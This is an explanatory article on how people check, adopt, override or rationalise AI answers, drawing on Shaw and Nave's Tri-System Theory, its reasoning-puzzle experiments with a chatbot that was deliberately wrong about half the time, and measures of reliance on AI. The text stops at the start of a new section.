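# How People Combine Their Own Reasoning with AI Answers: Checking, Adopting, Overriding and Explaining

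## What the patterns are and where their names come from

People who consult an AI system while working on a problem often already have a full or partial answer of their own when the AI responds. They may accept the AI's answer as it stands, ignore it, check it and then adopt it, or reject it and come up with reasons afterwards. In their preprint *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave, researchers at the Wharton School of the University of Pennsylvania, called the checking pattern "verify-then-adopt" and the rejecting pattern "override-then-rationalize". The preprint presents three experiments and a theory of what happens to human reasoning when an AI is always available. The two names draw on the vocabulary of that theory, which extends an older account of how people reason without AI.

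### A puzzle with a tempting wrong answer

If five machines make five widgets in five minutes, how long do 100 machines need to make 100 widgets? The correct answer is five minutes, although the number that first comes to mind is 100. Each machine makes one widget in five minutes, so 100 machines working at the same time make 100 widgets in five minutes.

The puzzle comes from the Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT), which Shane Frederick published in 2005. Each item has a tempting wrong answer and a correct one that takes a little deliberation. In The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on “Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial”* (2026), Shaw stressed that anyone who pauses over the intuitive answer can find out fairly easily that it is wrong. A wrong answer therefore more often means that someone didn't stop to think than that they couldn't do the arithmetic. The original items have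 become famous, and researchers now reword them. Shaw and Nave used seven adapted items. ČT24's *Lidé kapitulují před AI, varuje výzkum před dalekosáhlými dopady*, a report from Czech public television, illustrated the test with five AIs that write five programs in five minutes.

Dual-process theories explain the pull of 100 by dividing thinking into two types. System 1 is fast, intuitive and nearly effortless. System 2 is slow and deliberate, and people tend to avoid it when they can. In the same conversation, Nave illustrates the difference with arithmetic. The answer to two plus two comes at once, whereas 1,347 times 12 takes work that many people would skip unless paid. Daniel Kahneman's book *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011) made the two labels popular. In the versions of the theory most relevant here, people answer from System 1 by default and use System 2 when they notice a conflict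 or feel unsure. Deliberation may then confirm or replace the first answer.

Suppose Ruth gets the widget puzzle on a test, with no help. If she writes down 100 as soon as she reads it, she has used intuition. If she doubts that answer, considers what one machine does in five minutes, and ends up at 5, she has deliberated.

Not everyone accepts the division into two systems. Melnikoff and Bargh (2023), in *Hoist by its own petard*, argue that positing two systems raises questions about how they work, several of which have no plausible answers. De Neys (2022), in *Advancing theorizing about fast and slow thinking*, identifies a narrower assumption. Influential accounts attribute logical errors to a failure to correct an intuitive answer by deliberating, which assumes that intuition alone would not have given the correct answer. But some people may simply see that the answer is 5. Shaw and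 Nave concede that the two-system picture is simplistic but keep it because it explains a lot. Describing what someone does with a chatbot's answer requires only that people sometimes answer at once and sometimes stop to work things out, which can be true without two separate systems.

### A third system and six routes

Shaw and Nave's complaint about dual-process theories is that they assume all thinking happens inside the head. Their own Tri-System Theory adds System 3, or artificial cognition: reasoning that an AI system carries out outside the brain and that a person can call on. They give it four properties:

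- **External:** it runs on computers, outside the nervous system, and nobody can reach it by introspection.
- **Automated:** algorithms do the work, whether statistical, rule-based or generative.
- **Data-driven:** its accuracy depends on the data behind it, gaps and biases included.
- **Dynamic:** it responds to the person and the surroundings in real time.

The definition is wide. Google Maps and the matching algorithm of a dating service fall under it along with ChatGPT.

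According to Nave, System 3 is unusual because its answers look analytical, like those of System 2, but take about as little effort to get as those of System 1. The paper's comparison of the three systems also describes System 3 as emotion-neutral and nonpartisan. Teddy Downey, the executive editor of The Capitol Forum, asked the two researchers how anyone could tell a well-trained model from a badly trained one, and Nave conceded that they could not. Shaw replied that the theory concerns what the technology could be, not Claude, ChatGPT or Gemini as they are now. That defence is awkward because the theory's experiments used ChatGPT, but the routes don't depend on System 3 being neutral.

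Shaw and Nave list six "canonical routes" from a problem (the stimulus) to a response. The last column below gives each route's cognitive locus, their term for the system where the thinking mainly happens.

| Route | Sequence | Locus |
|---|---|---|
| Intuition | Stimulus → System 1 → response | System 1 |
| Deliberation | Stimulus → System 1 → conflict or uncertainty → System 2 → response | System 2 |
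| Cognitive offloading | Stimulus → System 1/2 → System 3 (assist) → System 1/2 → response | System 2 |
| Cognitive surrender | Stimulus → System 1 (brief) → System 3 → System 1 (optional) → response | System 3 |
| Recursive or hybrid routes | Examples only: System 3 → System 1 (retraining); System 2 → System 1 (rationalising) | Mixed |
| Autopilot | Stimulus → System 3 → response | System 3 |

Ruth could also use a chatbot for the puzzle. If she works out for herself that 100 machines make 20 widgets a minute and asks the chatbot only to divide 100 by 20, she is doing cognitive offloading. She hands over part of the task, keeps reasoning and judges what comes back. In cognitive surrender, she reads the puzzle, perhaps is drawn to the answer 100, types in the whole question and copies the chatbot's answer with minimal scrutiny. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*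 (2026) says that in surrender the external output supersedes the user's judgment instead of supporting it. Nave adds a further condition in Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026), that people who surrender adopt the AI's decision without recognising that they have handed it over. The paper claims only that users may not know when or why they have deferred. That claim is safer, since Ruth can know that she is copying and still not check.

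Surrender can lead to a correct answer. Ruth is right if the chatbot returns 5 and wrong if it returns 100, but she has surrendered in both cases. Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to a statistically superior system can be the best choice.

In autopilot, the person skips even the brief reading. Ruth would have to paste in the page unread or let a browser assistant fill in the box for her. According to the paper, the stimulus never enters the brain side. Few consultations literally fit that description, because someone normally decides to ask. In the paper's notation, only the word "brief" and an optional second glance separate surrender from autopilot.

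In the hybrid routes, Ruth uses both her own thinking and the AI's answer. Suppose the chatbot answers 5 while her intuition is still 100. She tests the 5 by reasoning that one machine makes one widget in five minutes, and a second machine next to it doesn't slow the first one down. The answer holds, so she writes 5. This is verify-then-adopt, in which she checks the AI's answer by some means of her own and then adopts it. Asking the chatbot whether it is sure would not count as checking.

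Ruth might instead find the chatbot's answer of 5 absurd because she assumes a hundred widgets must take longer than five. She writes 100. When her teacher asks why she ignored the chatbot, she says chatbots are bad at word problems, though she hadn't thought of that when she rejected the answer. This is override-then-rationalise, in which a person rejects the AI's answer and afterwards builds reasons that did not cause the rejection. If the chatbot had returned 100 and Ruth had rejected it because the one-machine check gave a different result, she would also have overridden the AI. But giving that reason would not be rationalising, because it was why she rejected the answer.

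Shaw and Nave use two plainer terms, "follow" and "override", to describe people's final answers. Following the AI means giving its answer as one's own, and overriding it means giving a different answer after consulting it. Following a wrong answer is overreliance, and rejecting a right one is underreliance. None of these terms describes how the person reached the answer, so Ruth followed a correct answer whether she tested the 5 or copied it.

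### One sentence and one table row

Shaw and Nave discuss the hybrid routes only briefly, although the names sound like parts of a worked-out typology. In one sentence of the introduction, they suggest that System 3 can prompt more deliberation when its outputs "violate expectations or introduce disfluency" (disfluency is the felt difficulty of reading or processing something), and that this creates hybrid routes, with the two names as examples. In their table, a single row lists verify-then-adopt, overriding System 3, post-hoc rationalisation and a long-run shift in a person's intuitions through repeated exposure to AI.

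The name "override-then-rationalize" occurs once in the main text. The table lists overriding and rationalising separately and doesn't connect them. The sample sequences don't help much either. One goes from System 3 to System 1 and the other from System 2 to System 1, but neither starts with a problem and ends with an answer, as the sequences for the other five routes do. In the same notation, verify-then-adopt would presumably be stimulus → System 1 → System 3 → System 2 (check) → response. This is hard to distinguish from offloading, where System 3 also comes between two stretches of the person's own thinking. The difference must be that in offloading the AI provides part of the work, which the person builds into her own answer, while in verify-then-adopt it provides a complete answer for her to test.

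The experiments did not measure the hybrid routes. When the AI was wrong, Shaw and Nave counted every participant who overrode it and answered correctly as having offloaded, whatever their reasoning. So in this paper, verify-then-adopt and override-then-rationalise are names for things people plausibly do, with no estimate of how often they do them.

A journal version might have filled the gap, but none seems to have been published. Shaw and Nave's manuscript is dated 11 January 2026, and a bibliographic record from June 2026 still lists it as a preprint of that date. A revised text may exist, but there is no clear sign of one.

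The second name also doesn't make clear who overrides whom. It could mean that the person overrides the AI and then finds reasons for having done so, or that the AI's answer overrides the person's own and she then finds reasons for the AI's answer. The paper supports both readings. When Shaw and Nave report override rates, they mean people who reject the AI's advice, and "override System 3" in the table fits this first reading. But their abstract defines surrender as adopting AI outputs, "overriding intuition (System 1) and deliberation (System 2)", and there the AI's output overrides the person's own thinking.

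The introduction favours the first reading, because it presents the hybrid routes as what happens when an AI output makes people think harder. It therefore makes sense to reserve override-then-rationalise for people who reject the AI's answer. The other case can be called adopt-then-rationalise, which is not Shaw and Nave's term. For example, Ruth copies a chatbot's answer of 100 without checking it. When her teacher asks about it, she explains that more widgets obviously need more time, as if she had reasoned that way from the start.

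### Automation bias and the extended mind

Automation bias, which Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka described in the 1990s, is one of two older ideas that overlap with these patterns. It concerns the errors people make when they work with an automated aid, either missing something because the aid did not flag it or doing something wrong because they followed its advice. Ruth shows automation bias if she copies a wrong answer of 100 but not if she copies a correct answer of 5, even though her thinking is the same in both cases. The patterns classify how a person reaches an answer, and any of them can lead to a right or wrong one.

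In 1998, Andy Clark and David Chalmers put forward the extended mind thesis, arguing that a notebook can be part of its owner's mind if it does the job that memory would otherwise do. As *Doom Researching* (2026) summarizes the thesis, such a resource must be reliably available, consistently used and functionally integrated with the person's own thinking. A chatbot might meet those conditions for someone who checks its answers and for someone who never does, so the thesis cannot be used to distinguish the patterns. In later work on generative AI, Clark recommends "extended cognitive hygiene", a set of critical habits for deciding which outside contributions to accept.

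### System of thought or source of advice

Researchers disagree about whether AI counts as a third cognitive system. In *Before You Think*, Bergamaschi Ganapini, Chiriatti and colleagues (2026) argue that cognitive surrender is not new. A patient who accepts a doctor's diagnosis without understanding the reasoning does what Ruth does when she copies the chatbot's answer, which is already known in philosophy as epistemic deference. They expect that a confident human adviser who gave the same answers as Shaw and Nave's chatbot would get much the same results, with high adoption, few overrides and inflated confidence. If AI advice differs from human advice only in scale, speed or availability, the difference is one of degree and can be explained without a new cognitive system.

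Shaw and Nave reply that no human adviser resembles an AI closely enough. Shaw told Wharton Executive Education that a human expert knows one domain and is not always available, whereas an AI covers many domains at any hour and speaks confidently, with few markers of doubt. Hesitation and qualification normally prompt people to weigh advice. When Downey asked whether talking to another person might bring on a similar surrender, Nave answered that System 3, unlike any human, is very easy to use, is always available and never gets tired.

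Most of the items on this list are differences in degree, which the critics had already granted. An experiment with a human adviser in the chatbot's place would settle the matter, but Shaw and Nave's studies had no such condition. The critics have not run that experiment either, and some of the evidence they cite counts against their forecast. Bergamaschi Ganapini and colleagues cite experiments by Glickman and Sharot (2025) in which contact with AI amplified people's biases significantly more than contact with other people did. If that result carries over to advice on reasoning problems, a human adviser would not have the same effect as the chatbot.

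The critics also think that the name contradicts itself. People surrender to something outside them, not to a part of their own mind, so an AI they surrender to cannot be a system of the mind alongside the other two. The strength of this objection depends on how System 3 is described. In the paper, System 3 "exists outside the self" and only its consequences become internal, which is consistent with surrendering to it. Shaw and Nave make stronger claims elsewhere. In PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, Shaw describes System 3 as bringing AI "into the human cognitive architecture", and in Knowledge at Wharton's *Is AI Changing How We Make Decisions?*, Nave calls artificial cognition a "third module". The objection is stronger against those descriptions than against Nave's other claim in the Wharton interview, that the mere existence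 of such a system changes how people use intuition and deliberation, because an outside source of advice could do that too.

Bergamaschi Ganapini and colleagues prefer a view they call System 0, in which AI filters, ranks and frames information before a person starts to think, as the AI summaries in Google Search do, and becomes part of the user's mind with habitual use. They criticise Tri-System Theory for focusing on separate consultations, which they consider less and less typical of how people encounter AI. They may be right about AI in general, but people can only verify or override an answer they recognise as coming from outside their own thinking, and System 0 in its full form describes people who no longer make that distinction.

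## How to tell which pattern a person followed

When Ruth hands in her test with a 5 next to the widget puzzle, her teacher can't tell whether she checked the chatbot's answer or copied it. Psychologists have the same difficulty, because the patterns differ in how people reach an answer and most experiments record the answer itself. Shaw and Nave's three experiments recorded little beyond final answers and confidence, but we can still infer a fair amount from them.

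### A chatbot that was wrong about half the time

In all three experiments, participants typed answers to the seven reworded CRT puzzles. When they had access to AI, they could ask ChatGPT (running GPT-4o) anything in a chat window within the survey, or leave the window closed. Hidden instructions made the chatbot answer questions about the current puzzle with either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, stated confidently and with a short explanation. Which answer it gave was randomized separately for each trial (one person's attempt at one puzzle).

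Shaw told PsyPost that this set-up matters because showing people a made-up "AI-generated answer" is different from letting them decide whether, when and how to consult a live system. Researchers should randomise the AI's accuracy only on the item they are studying and leave the rest of its behaviour alone. Randomising should also make the people who saw a correct answer much like those who saw a wrong one, because participants opened the chat before they could know which they would get. In Study 1, they opened it about equally often on both kinds of trial (54.4% and 52.8%).

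In Study 1, 359 people solved puzzles in a university laboratory, 121 of them alone and 238 with access to the chatbot. Participants who consulted it followed 92.7% of its correct answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. People working alone got 45.8% of the puzzles right. People with access got 71.0% right when the chatbot was correct and 31.5% when it was wrong, including trials where they didn't open the chat.

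The consultation and follow rates closely predict those accuracy figures. If people who left the chat closed did as well as the group without a chatbot, accuracy with a correct chatbot should be 54.4% of 92.7%, plus 45.6% of 45.8%, or 71.3%. The observed accuracy was 71.0%, so having a chatbot on the screen seems to have had little effect on people who ignored it.

Access to the chatbot also raised confidence. Participants who had it rated their confidence at 77.0 out of 100 on average, against 65.3 for those who worked alone. Chatbot users who happened to get more wrong answers were not significantly less confident than those who got fewer.

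In Study 2, 485 people could use the chatbot on every puzzle except one, which was placed at random and served as the baseline. Shaw and Nave gave 228 of them 30 seconds per puzzle and the other 257 unlimited time. On the baseline puzzle, 46.9% of people without a time limit answered correctly, compared with 32.6% of those with one. People with the time limit opened the chat on 49.9% of trials and the others on 53.9%, although the researchers had expected time pressure to increase reliance on AI.

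Shaw and Nave also compared the 315 people who opened the chat at least twice with the 170 who used it once or never. The time limit lowered accuracy by 17.5 points among the less frequent users, but by only 8.7 points (from 80.0% to 71.3%) among the frequent users when the chatbot was correct. They conclude that accurate AI buffers the effect of time pressure. Their pooled data support this conclusion less, because time pressure lowered accuracy by 13.5 points both without a chatbot and with a correct one, although accuracy started higher with the correct chatbot.

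Study 3 tested whether money and feedback would make people more careful. Of its 450 online participants, 238 earned 20 cents and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned after every puzzle whether they had been right. The other 212 got neither. The paid group overrode 42.3% of the wrong answers they consulted, compared with 20.0% in the control group. They also followed slightly more of the correct ones (92.2% compared with 87.6%). Because money and feedback always came together, their separate effects are unknown.

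The override rates suggest that payment helped somewhat, but the accuracy figures are less encouraging. Paid participants got 64.2% right on the baseline puzzle and 45.5% right when the chatbot was wrong, a drop of 18.7 points. The control group fell from 42.4% to 30.7%, a drop of 11.7 points. Paid participants tried harder and did better in every condition, but they still did much worse with a wrong chatbot than they did alone.

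In Study 3, participants rated their confidence after each puzzle. Ratings averaged 82.2 with the chatbot available and 77.5 on the baseline puzzle, and they didn't depend on whether the chatbot was right. But a rating ten points higher was associated with 22% higher odds of a correct answer.

Shaw and Nave then pooled the data, including a small online replication of Study 1, for a total of 1,372 people and 9,593 trials. The odds of a correct answer were 16 times as high when the chatbot was right as when it was wrong. An odds ratio can look much larger than the same difference in percentages. In Study 1, people were correct 71.0% of the time with a correct chatbot and 31.5% with a wrong one, a little more than a factor of two. The more often people consulted the chatbot, the more closely their accuracy followed its accuracy. But people chose how often to consult it, so this last relationship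 may partly reflect differences between people.

Trust in AI was the most consistent personal predictor. In Study 1, people who reported more trust opened the chat more often and followed wrong answers more often. Trust again predicted following the chatbot in Study 2. Participants filled in the trust questionnaire after the puzzles, so their experience with the chatbot may have shaped their answers.

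The evidence on thinking style is more mixed. PsyPost reported that people high in need for cognition, the tendency to seek out and enjoy effortful thinking, recognised and rejected wrong outputs more often. In Study 1 they got more puzzles right when the chatbot was wrong, but they also opened the chat less. Once they had opened it, their rate of following didn't differ reliably from other people's. People with higher fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, followed wrong answers less often in Study 1, but fluid intelligence didn't predict following in Study 2. In the pooled data, people higher in either trait were more likely to resist wrong answers.

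### What a wrong answer reveals

Shaw and Nave separated surrender from offloading by looking only at trials where the person opened the chat and the chatbot gave a wrong answer. They counted following that answer as surrender, rejecting it and answering correctly as offloading, and rejecting it but giving another wrong answer as a failed override. Across the experiments, 73.2% of these trials were surrender, 19.7% were offloading and 7.1% were failed overrides. With incentives and feedback, offloading rose to 37.1% and surrender fell to 57.9%. Under time pressure, offloading fell to 6.2% and failed overrides rose to 13.8%.

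These labels describe outcomes sensibly, but they are less reliable as descriptions of thinking. Suppose the chatbot tells Ruth 100. She works through the puzzle herself, makes the usual mistake, also gets 100 and writes it down. This is coded as surrender, although she deliberated and even tried to check. Or suppose she had already worked out 5 before opening the chat, glances at the 100 and ignores it. This is coded as offloading, although she didn't leave any of the reasoning to the chatbot.

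When the chatbot is correct, the method can't distinguish testing its answer from copying it, because Ruth ends up with a 5 either way. Shaw and Nave therefore classify only trials where the chatbot is wrong. That is reasonable in an experiment where the chatbot errs about half the time. Outside the laboratory, people often consult systems that are right far more often, so most consultations would not show which pattern a person followed.

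Override-then-rationalise is even harder to detect, because it requires knowing the person's reasons as well as the answer. Shaw and Nave list shorter justifications among the expected signs of surrender but report no data on justifications.

### Estimating how many people checked

Comparing the follow rates for correct and wrong answers partly solves this problem. The overall follow rate alone is a poor measure of how well people judge the AI's answers. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) uses the running example of a person who makes ten yes-or-no decisions with an AI that is right on seven of them. Suppose she follows seven of its recommendations, a follow rate of 70%. She gets all ten decisions right if those are the seven correct recommendations, but only four right if they are the three wrong ones and four correct ones.

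The difference between the two rates, the follow-rate gap, allows a rough estimate of how much checking went on. Suppose that in a share *v* of consultations the person checks the answer perfectly, which means following it if it is correct and overriding it if it is wrong. In all the others, people follow at a single rate *f*, whatever the answer is. The two follow rates are then:

- for correct answers, *v* + (1 − *v*)*f*
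- for wrong answers, (1 − *v*)*f*

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves *v*. On these assumptions, the follow-rate gap is the share of consultations in which people checked.

| Group | Correct when working alone | Followed correct AI | Followed wrong AI | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | 45.8% | 92.7% | 79.8% | 12.9 |
| Study 2, no time limit | 46.9% | 80.3% | 74.6% | 5.7 |
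| Study 2, time pressure | 32.6% | 67.4% | 72.3% | −4.9 |
| Study 3, control | 42.4% | 87.6% | 80.0% | 7.6 |
| Study 3, incentives and feedback | 64.2% | 92.2% | 57.7% | 34.5 |

In Study 1, people checked the AI's answer in an estimated 13% or so of consultations. This figure is the share of wrong answers they overrode (20.2%) minus the share of correct answers they overrode (7.3%). The subtraction removes overriding that had nothing to do with spotting an error. Whether 13% is too little checking depends on how much effort a check takes and how much benefit it brings.

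In Study 3, the estimated share of consultations with a check rises from 7.6% in the control group to 34.5% with incentives and feedback. Working back to *f* shows that, in consultations without a check, people followed the chatbot about 87% of the time in the control group and 88% with incentives and feedback. If the model is roughly right, incentives and feedback got more people to check but hardly changed how often people followed the chatbot when they didn't check. The real share of checks in the control group could be close to zero. Shaw and Nave report the control figure as 7.5, but they find no reliable difference in that group when they use a statistical model that allows for differences between people and between puzzles.

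Real checks can also fail. Suppose people who check never reject a correct answer but catch only 60% of the wrong ones. Study 1's gap of 12.9 points would then mean that people checked in 21.5% of consultations (12.9 divided by 0.6). The gap is best read as a measure of how well people told correct answers from wrong ones, and it will usually miss some attempts at checking.

Even so, it guards against the common mistake of assuming that people who follow advice more often are judging it better. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) added written explanations to AI advice. The share of trials on which people followed correct advice or overrode wrong advice rose by 2.1 points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. There was no sign that the explanations helped people tell good advice from bad. People overrode 40.0% of the wrong advice without explanations and 37.7% with them, and the effect of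 explanations on following didn't differ reliably between correct and wrong advice. Following advice more often is enough to raise the overall score if the advice is right often enough.

### Why the gap turned negative under time pressure

People under time pressure in Study 2 followed 67.4% of correct answers and 72.3% of wrong ones, so the formula gives −4.9% as the share of checks, which is impossible. Some of this may be noise, since Shaw and Nave found no reliable evidence that the time limit changed how selectively people followed the chatbot. But some features of the experiment also break the formula's assumptions.

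Shaw and Nave scored a timeout as an incorrect answer, but someone who opens the chat and then submits nothing hasn't followed the AI. For the timed group in Study 2, the paper gives a follow rate of 72.3% on wrong answers, yet its coding of the same trials leaves 80.0% for surrender, which should be the same quantity. In the incentivised group of Study 3, which had no time limit, the two figures nearly agree (57.7% and 57.9%). Timeouts may explain the discrepancy in Study 2. The figures would agree if about one trial in ten ended in a timeout that the follow rate included and the coding left out, though this is a guess. If timeouts were equally common with correct and wrong AI answers, they would lower both follow rates by the same proportion, so the higher rate would remain higher.

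The more likely cause is that the chatbot's wrong answer was always the intuitive one. Suppose Ruth has 30 seconds, opens the chat, has no time to read it and writes down her own first idea, 100. She appears to have followed the chatbot if it gave the wrong answer, 100, and to have overridden it if it gave the correct answer, 5. Her behaviour therefore raises the follow rate for wrong answers and lowers it for correct ones, even though she ignored the chatbot in both cases.

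Suppose people keep their own answer in a share *k* of consultations, whatever the chatbot gave, and that this answer is correct with probability *p* and the tempting wrong one with probability *q*. The gap is then *v* + *k*(*p* − *q*). Under time pressure, people working alone were right 32.6% of the time. If all their errors were the tempting ones, *p* − *q* is about −35 points. A gap of −4.9 points could then arise with no checking at all (*v* = 0) if hurried people wrote down their first idea in only 14% of consultations.

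The same formula casts some doubt on the best result in the table. With incentives and feedback, people working alone were right 64.2% of the time, so *p* − *q* is at least 28 points. If they too kept their own answers in 14% of consultations, this alone would add at least four points to the gap. Part of the 34.5-point gap may therefore come from people who were good at the puzzles and simply stuck to their own answers. This can't explain much of the rise over the control group, but the gap will tend to exaggerate checking where people are good at the task and hide it where they are bad at it.

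A hurried person might also check the chatbot's answer by feel. The wrong answer, 100, feels right and the correct answer, 5, feels wrong, so someone checking this way would reject wrong answers less often than correct ones. In these experiments the wrong answer was also the one people expected, and final answers can't separate the two.

### Recording an answer before the advice

Most of these problems come from not knowing what people would have answered without the chatbot. This is the main criticism of follow rates that Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) make in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*. Someone who gives the same answer as a correct AI may have judged the advice well, or may already have had that answer in mind. In Study 1, people working alone got 45.8% of the puzzles right, so the 92.7% who followed correct advice probably include many who didn't need it.

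Their remedy comes from older research on human advisers. The participant gives an answer, receives the advice and then gives a final answer. Schemmer and colleagues set aside the cases in which the first answer and the advice agree, because nobody can tell which one the person relied on. If one is correct and the other wrong, there are four possible outcomes. The last column of the table adds the patterns from Tri-System Theory that would fit each outcome.

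| First answer | AI answer | Final answer | Outcome | Patterns that fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Correct | Correct | Correct AI reliance | Verify-then-adopt; surrender |
| Wrong | Correct | Wrong | Incorrect self-reliance | Override after a faulty check; override-then-rationalise |
| Correct | Wrong | Correct | Correct self-reliance | Override after a good check; override-then-rationalise |
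| Correct | Wrong | Wrong | Incorrect AI reliance | Surrender; adoption after a faulty check |

Schemmer and colleagues turn these counts into two measures. Relative AI reliance is the share of people who switch to the correct answer, among those who start out wrong and get correct advice. Relative self-reliance is the share who keep their correct answer, among those who start out right and get wrong advice. If 50 students wrongly answer 100, then see the chatbot's correct answer of 5, and 40 switch to it, their relative AI reliance is 80%. If another 50 correctly answer 5, then see the chatbot's wrong answer of 100, and 20 stay with 5, their relative self-reliance is 40%.

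Reporting only one of these would mislead, since a person who always switches scores 100% on the first and zero on the second. For example, *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that people switched to correct advice more often when explanations used examples than when they listed the features the AI had relied on. But people who saw examples also kept their own correct answers less often than people who got no explanation.

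The reasoning behind the follow-rate gap also applies here. If a share *v* of people check perfectly and the rest switch to the AI's answer at the same rate whether it is right or wrong, then *v* is relative AI reliance plus relative self-reliance minus 100%. For the students above, that is 80 + 40 − 100, or 20%. Unlike the follow-rate gap, this estimate isn't distorted by people who already had the AI's answer or by people who always keep their first answer. But it assumes that students who start out right check no better than students who start out wrong, which is doubtful.

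Researchers have largely adopted the two-answer design. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance on AI, and 20 of them recorded an answer before the advice. Ten reported relative AI reliance and nine reported relative self-reliance. Eight reported the switch fraction, which *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines as the share of initial disagreements in which the person moves to the AI's answer. The switch fraction is easy to compute but doesn't account for whether the AI was right. Most participants were laypeople, and about a third of the studies simulated the AI, so the measures are better established than the rates found with them.

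For numerical estimates, another measure is the weight of advice, which is the distance a person moves from their first answer towards the advice, divided by the distance between that answer and the advice. If Ruth guesses that a jar holds 400 sweets, the chatbot estimates 600 and she settles on 450, she has moved 50 out of a possible 200, so the weight is 0.25. This measure records compromises that a simple count of follows and overrides would miss. It suits the widget puzzle badly, because a sensible person either moves all the way to 5 or keeps their first answer. Averages can also be misleading, since a mean weight of 0.5 may come from a group in which everyone moved halfway or from one in which half the people switched completely and the other half ignored the advice. Moving halfway doesn't prove that a person examined the advice either, because splitting the difference takes very little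 thought.

Asking people for their own answer before showing them the AI's changes the consultation being studied. Schoeffer and colleagues point out that people may anchor on what they wrote first, and that many real decisions include no separate human answer before the AI gives its own.

It also doesn't solve the oldest problem, which is telling whether a person checked the advice before adopting it. A student who moves from 100 to the chatbot's 5 might have tested the new answer or simply given in, so the first row of the table lists both verify-then-adopt and surrender. To separate them, a researcher has to look at what the student does between seeing the advice and giving the final answer.

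### Watching the consultation itself

Time is the easiest thing to record. If Ruth copies the chatbot's 5 two seconds after it appears, she can hardly have checked it. A long pause is harder to interpret, since she may be checking, hesitating or distracted. The time between the AI's answer and her own is more useful than the total time, which also includes typing the question and waiting for the reply. Shaw and Nave mention response times among the outcomes they modelled but give no result for them in the main text.

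*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) uses time as evidence on a much larger scale. It reports that generative AI reduced both the time students spent on maths problems and how much they learned from them. The effects varied with age and supervision, and the paper interprets them as cognitive surrender across a whole population. It bases this argument on a comparison with calculators, spreadsheets and search engines, which also saved students a lot of time but without a similar loss of retained knowledge, supposedly because students still did the reasoning themselves.

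The drop in learning makes this stronger evidence of surrender than a drop in time alone would be. Students who check an answer quickly also finish sooner, but they would probably remember something about how the problem works. Students may also learn less because checking a finished solution, even properly, may teach less than producing one. And we can't tell from a pattern across a population which of two students with the same correct answer checked it.

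Clicks and eye movements are more specific. A click can show that someone opened a source or copied the AI's text into the answer box. Eye tracking can show whether Ruth went back to the puzzle after reading the chatbot's answer, as one would expect if she were testing it. Neither records what she was thinking. She may open a source without reading it, or reread the puzzle only to see which unit the answer needs. She could also do the one-machine check in her head while looking at the chatbot's reply.

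Mental effort produces physical signs. *Measuring the effect of mental workload and explanations on appropriate AI reliance* (Zhang, Ketenci Argın and colleagues, 2024) reports a laboratory experiment with EEG, which records electrical activity from the scalp. A measure of workload could show that someone was thinking hard when making a decision, but not whether she was testing the answer or looking for an excuse to reject it.

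Chat logs show what people asked for, such as whether Ruth asked the AI to do a single division or solve the whole puzzle. Shaw recommended in his PsyPost interview that researchers observe what people ask, although the main results of his own paper cover only whether people opened the chat. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) surveys earlier experiments, including two that used this kind of record. One tracked follow-up questions about confidence and verification, and the other tracked whether users copied, extended, edited or corrected the AI's text. Logs don't record anything done outside the chat window, such as a check on paper.

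Sometimes adding an answer option is enough to tell the patterns apart. In the CRT experiments, everyone was asked for a number, so a person with no idea looked the same as a person with a firm view. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants could decline to answer. The AI was almost always wrong and participants were paid for accuracy, yet those who had its advice were less willing to admit that they didn't know. The extra option shows that AI advice can lead people to commit to an answer when they would otherwise suspend judgement, which a count of follows and overrides would miss, but it doesn't show why. People may trust the AI, they may find it easier to commit once they have an answer in front of them, or the fluent text may reduce the doubt that would otherwise make them pause.

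People's own reports of how much they rely on AI are a weak guide to which pattern they followed. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), stated reliance accounted for about 18% of the variation in how often participants agreed with the AI's advice. Participants who used the AI's explanations more tended to report more reliance on it, while those who used the underlying evidence more tended to report less. Whether people used explanations or evidence is a better sign of surrendering or checking than any measure of how often they followed the AI, because evidence gives them something to test the answer against.

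Of these methods, thinking aloud comes closest to showing the reasoning itself. If Ruth talks while she works, a listener can hear her try the case of one machine before she accepts the 5. It is also the only one of these methods with a real chance of catching override-then-rationalise, because a recording can show that she rejected the answer first and said chatbots are bad at word problems only when her teacher asked. The method is slow, so samples stay small. People may never put quick intuitions into words, so silence before a rejection doesn't prove that there was no reason for it. Having to explain herself to a listener may also lead Ruth to check an answer she would have copied if alone.

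## Answering first or seeing the AI's answer first

Researchers ask people for their own answer before showing them the AI's so that they can measure reliance, but asking first also changes what people do with the AI's answer. Anyone using a chatbot can also choose to answer first. Ruth can write down her answer to the widget puzzle before she opens the chat, or she can paste the puzzle in straight away and start from the AI's answer.

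### Anchoring and comparison

If Ruth looks at the AI's answer first, the main risk is anchoring, the tendency to keep a judgement close to whatever one saw before making it. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published the classic demonstration in 1974. People watched a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65 and then estimated what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The median estimate was 25 among those who saw 10 and 45 among those who saw 65, even though the wheel had nothing to do with the question. A chatbot's answer is at least relevant, so people have more reason to stay close to it.

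Writing an answer first gives Ruth something to compare the chatbot's answer with. If she has worked out 5 and the chatbot gives 100, she knows that at least one of them is wrong. Someone with no answer of her own sees only a plausible number. But the comparison helps only when the answers differ. If Ruth also came up with 100 at first, the chatbot's answer will probably reassure her.

A person's own first answer can also become an anchor. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) reviews earlier research that suggests why people find it hard to reverse a decision. They don't want to waste the effort they have already put in, they favour evidence that supports what they decided, and they tend to regret reversals more, even when the reversal improved the outcome. Answering first therefore replaces the AI's answer with the person's own as the anchor, and whether that helps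 depends largely on which answer is more likely to be right.

### Radiologists reading X-rays of dogs

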